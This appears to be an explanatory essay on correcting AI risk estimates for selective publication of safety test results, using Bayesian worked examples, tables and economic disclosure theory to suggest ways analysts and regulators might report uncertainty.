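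In the comments on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI's researchers defended asking experts narrow questions, which they said are easier to reason about and make disagreements visible. They were replying to a reader who argued that experts should instead estimate the total damage directly, using everything known about an AI model. Narrow questions also help correct for selective publication. If experts estimate only what a model of a given ability could do, an analyst can treat doubts about the published score separately. An expert who estimates total damage may already have discounted the score, in which case correcting for selection would count the same doubt twice.

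### One pass from one test, or from five

Bayes' theorem shows how much a selected result should change a belief. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a new AI model is dangerous. A dangerous model passes a certain safety test with probability 0.2, because testers sometimes fail to draw out its abilities, and a safe model passes with probability 0.95. If the developer ran the test once and published a pass, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to

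$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.2}{0.2 \times 0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.95} = 5\%.$$

This holds even if the developer would have hidden a failure, because a reader who sees a pass knows that the only test produced a pass. Let $w$ be the probability that the developer publishes a pass when the model passes. If $w$ is the same for dangerous and safe models, it multiplies every term in the fraction and cancels.

Now suppose the developer ran five independent tests of this kind and published one pass. If it would always show one pass when it had one, the reader has learned only that at least one of the five tests produced a pass. A dangerous model achieves that with probability $1 - 0.8^5$, or 0.67, and a safe one almost always does. The chance that the model is dangerous is therefore about 14%. For $k$ tests,

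$$P(\text{dangerous}) = \frac{0.2\,(1-0.8^k)}{0.2\,(1-0.8^k) + 0.8\,(1-0.05^k)}.$$

| Tests run | Chance that the model is dangerous, after one published pass |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 18% |
| Unlimited | 20% |

With unlimited tests, any model will eventually pass one, so the pass is worthless and the estimate stays at 20%.

Andrews and Kasy describe the same contrast in general terms. If every study measures a different quantity, and the analyst knows how those quantities are distributed, selection that depends only on the result does not change what the analyst should conclude from a published result. If all the studies measure the same quantity, as five tests of one AI model do, the analyst has to divide the likelihood of each published result by the overall chance of publication, which depends on the unknown quantity itself.

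The 14% estimate depends on how the developer chose which result to publish. If it had picked one of the five tests at random before seeing any results, the estimate would be 5% again. If it would have published every pass, a single published pass would mean the model had failed the other four tests and was almost certainly dangerous. The estimate would also move back towards 5% if a weakness in the testers' methods made all five tests miss the same danger, because they would then act almost like a single test.

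The cancellation also fails if the developer's decision to publish depends on more than the result. Suppose developers of dangerous models publish every pass because they need the reassurance, while developers of safe models publish only half. A published pass from a single test then leaves a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, instead of 5%.

### Silence as evidence

A missing result can be evidence too. Suppose the analyst knows that the developer ran the test once, and that developers publish the result with probability 0.3 if the model is dangerous and 0.9 if it is safe. Silence then raises the chance of danger from 20% to about 64%:

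$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.7}{0.2 \times 0.7 + 0.8 \times 0.1} = 0.64.$$

Suppose a developer uses the test described above and decides whether to publish each result based only on whether the model passed. If it publishes 94% of passes and 14% of failures, it will publish 30% of results for dangerous models and 90% for safe ones. The next table covers 1,000 AI models, of which 200 are dangerous.

| What readers see | Dangerous models | Safe models | Chance that such a model is dangerous |
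|---|---|---|---|
| A pass | 38 | 714 | 5% |
| A failure | 22 | 6 | 80% |
| Nothing | 140 | 80 | 64% |

An analyst who looked only at published results would miss 140 of the 200 dangerous models, the ones in the bottom row. In the corresponding likelihood that Andrews and Kasy give for research studies, an unpublished study that is known to exist contributes the probability that it would go unpublished.

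The estimated chance of danger when a developer publishes nothing depends more on how often developers with safe models publish than on how often developers with dangerous models do. If developers with safe models published 70% of the time instead of 90%, the estimate would fall from 64% to 37%. If developers with dangerous models published 10% of the time instead of 30%, it would rise only from 64% to 69%. An analyst should therefore ask experts how reliably developers publish favourable results.

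Developers of many AI products rarely publish safety results, so a missing result is weak evidence of danger. Staufer and colleagues found published internal safety results for at most five of 30 AI agents. If developers publish results for 20% of safe agents and 10% of dangerous ones, a missing result raises the estimated probability that an agent is dangerous only from 20% to 22%. A missing result should raise the estimate more when the developer reported the same test for its previous model, as Anthropic had done with biology uplift trials before Opus 4.7.

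The analyst may not know whether the developer ran the test. The next table is based on the original publication rates of 30% and 90% and the assumption that developers of dangerous models are as likely to run the test as developers of safe ones.

| Chance that the developer ran the test | Chance that the model is dangerous, after silence |
|---|---|
| 100% | 64% |
| 80% | 40% |
| 50% | 28% |
| 20% | 22% |

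A public list of the tests each developer ran would therefore be valuable, even without scores. In the 50% row, it would raise the estimate to 64% for a developer that had run the test but published no result, and return it to 20% for one that had not run it. If developers avoid running a test when they expect a bad result, the estimate for those that had not run it should be above 20%.

### Why sceptical readers do not force disclosure

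If readers treat unpublished results as bad news, developers have a reason to publish them. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed that this pressure can force sellers to reveal everything.

Suppose developers' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and readers know that every developer has a score. If nobody publishes, readers assume each score is 50, so developers with scores above 50 gain by publishing. Readers then infer that the developers who haven't published average 25, so those with scores between 25 and 50 publish as well. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a developer with a score of 0 has nothing to gain by publishing.

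In Milgrom's model, a salesman can be vague but cannot lie, and the buyer assumes the worst that is consistent with the salesman's report. The salesman's best strategy is then to disclose everything. In a second version, the buyer can take in only some of the salesman's data, so the salesman shows the most favourable items and the buyer assumes that none of the rest is better than the worst one shown. A system card with limited space is a similar case, and so is the developer that shows one pass out of five.

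Both versions require the buyer to know how much data the salesman has. Milgrom mentions the case in which the buyer cannot check this but does not explore it. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, examined the related puzzle of why managers withhold information that would not reduce their firms' earnings if released. According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), a common theme of later work is that unravelling fails when readers are unsure how much evidence someone has and that person cannot prove they have none.

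In the safety-score example, suppose only three-quarters of developers ran the test and readers cannot tell which. The process now stops at a score of 33, and developers who score lower stay silent. A quarter of all developers have no score, and readers assume these would average 50. Another quarter ran the test and scored below 33, with an average of 17. The silent developers together average 33, so one with a score of 30 looks better by staying silent. Being more sceptical of silent developers would be a mistake, because readers already have their average right.

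Drawbacks to publishing have a similar effect. If publishing is as bad for a developer as losing 10 points in readers' eyes, developers with scores below 20 will stay silent. Readers will assume that silent developers score 10 on average, so a developer with a score of 20 would end up with 10 whether or not it published. For AI developers, the drawback may be the staff time needed or the risk of helping an attacker.

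Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2023), in *Disclosing to Informed Traders*, study financial markets and find that managers disclose only sufficiently favourable news, but that public information can lead them to disclose more. If the same is true of AI, independent tests could prompt developers to publish results they would otherwise withhold.

Readers are also less sceptical than the theory assumes. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which some participants could disclose a piece of information and others had to guess it. The first group disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and many in the second group underestimated how bad the withheld news was unless they had repeated feedback. Readers of system cards rarely get such feedback, since withheld scores usually stay withheld.

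Not publishing a result can be a sign of quality. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) cites research finding that top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely. The highest-rated restaurants did not display their hygiene ratings either. An AI developer with a strong reputation may likewise see little to gain from publishing another reassuring score, so an analyst shouldn't assume the same publication rate for all developers.

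### Three ways to report the result

An analyst who has seen one passed test but doesn't know how many tests the developer ran can report a corrected point estimate, a range of estimates under different assumptions about selection, or a single estimate from a wider prior that spreads probability over those assumptions. The table applies all three to the example with a 20% starting probability.

| Report | Chance that the model is dangerous | What experts must supply |
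|---|---|---|
| Corrected point estimate | 14%, assuming five tests | The number of tests and the rule for choosing what to publish |
| Range | 5% to 18%, for one to ten tests | The lowest and highest plausible number of tests |
| Wider prior | 11%, if one, five and ten tests have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% | A probability for each number of tests |

Although the corrected point estimate uses the fewest numbers, it requires the most knowledge. It is appropriate if an auditor or a register supplies the count. If the five is a guess, the 14% is also a guess, and readers will probably mistake it for a measurement. Corrections that use a selection function have the same problem when nobody knows the function.

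A range is easier for experts to give, because they may agree that a developer ran at most ten tests while disagreeing about the most likely number. Published results may show that at least some selection took place, but they cannot put an upper limit on how much harm it did. *When is p-hacking detectable?* (2025) shows that some selective reporting leaves no trace in published results, for instance when researchers combine a result with other information about the true effect before deciding whether to report it. The upper limit therefore has to come from people who know how developers work, or from a count of unpublished tests, as with the Copas-Jackson bound.

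A wider prior produces the single figure that a risk model needs. In the SaferAI models, the prior would be the set of probabilities for the levels of ability. It should usually be shifted upward as well as widened, because if a developer hides alarming scores, the true ability is more likely to be above the published one than below it. The weakness of this method is that analysts who choose different weights will get different answers, and the final figure doesn't show how much the weights contributed.

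Each extra quantity also takes up experts' time. SaferAI's researchers left out links between their factors partly because experts would have had to estimate more parameters, and poor estimates could do more harm than good. Correcting for selection would add less work, because the same published score feeds many factors. For each benchmark, an expert would have to make only one more estimate, of how likely the model is to have each level of ability given the published score. People who have worked on system cards are better suited to making that estimate than cybersecurity experts.

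A range is the best of the three for publication because it shows whether selection matters to the decision. Suppose a regulator requires extra safeguards when the chance of danger exceeds 10%. The estimate is below 10% if the developer ran one or two tests and above 10% if it ran three or more, so the regulator should ask whether the developer ran more than two. If the threshold were 25%, the answer would not matter, because hidden tests of this kind cannot raise the estimate above its starting value of 20%.

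Unravelling is more likely to work for the number of tests than for their results. A developer cannot plausibly claim not to know how many tests it ran, and it can easily disclose the number. If an auditor can check the answer, a developer that ran only one test has a strong reason to say so, and the regulator can treat a refusal to answer as evidence that the developer ran more than one.
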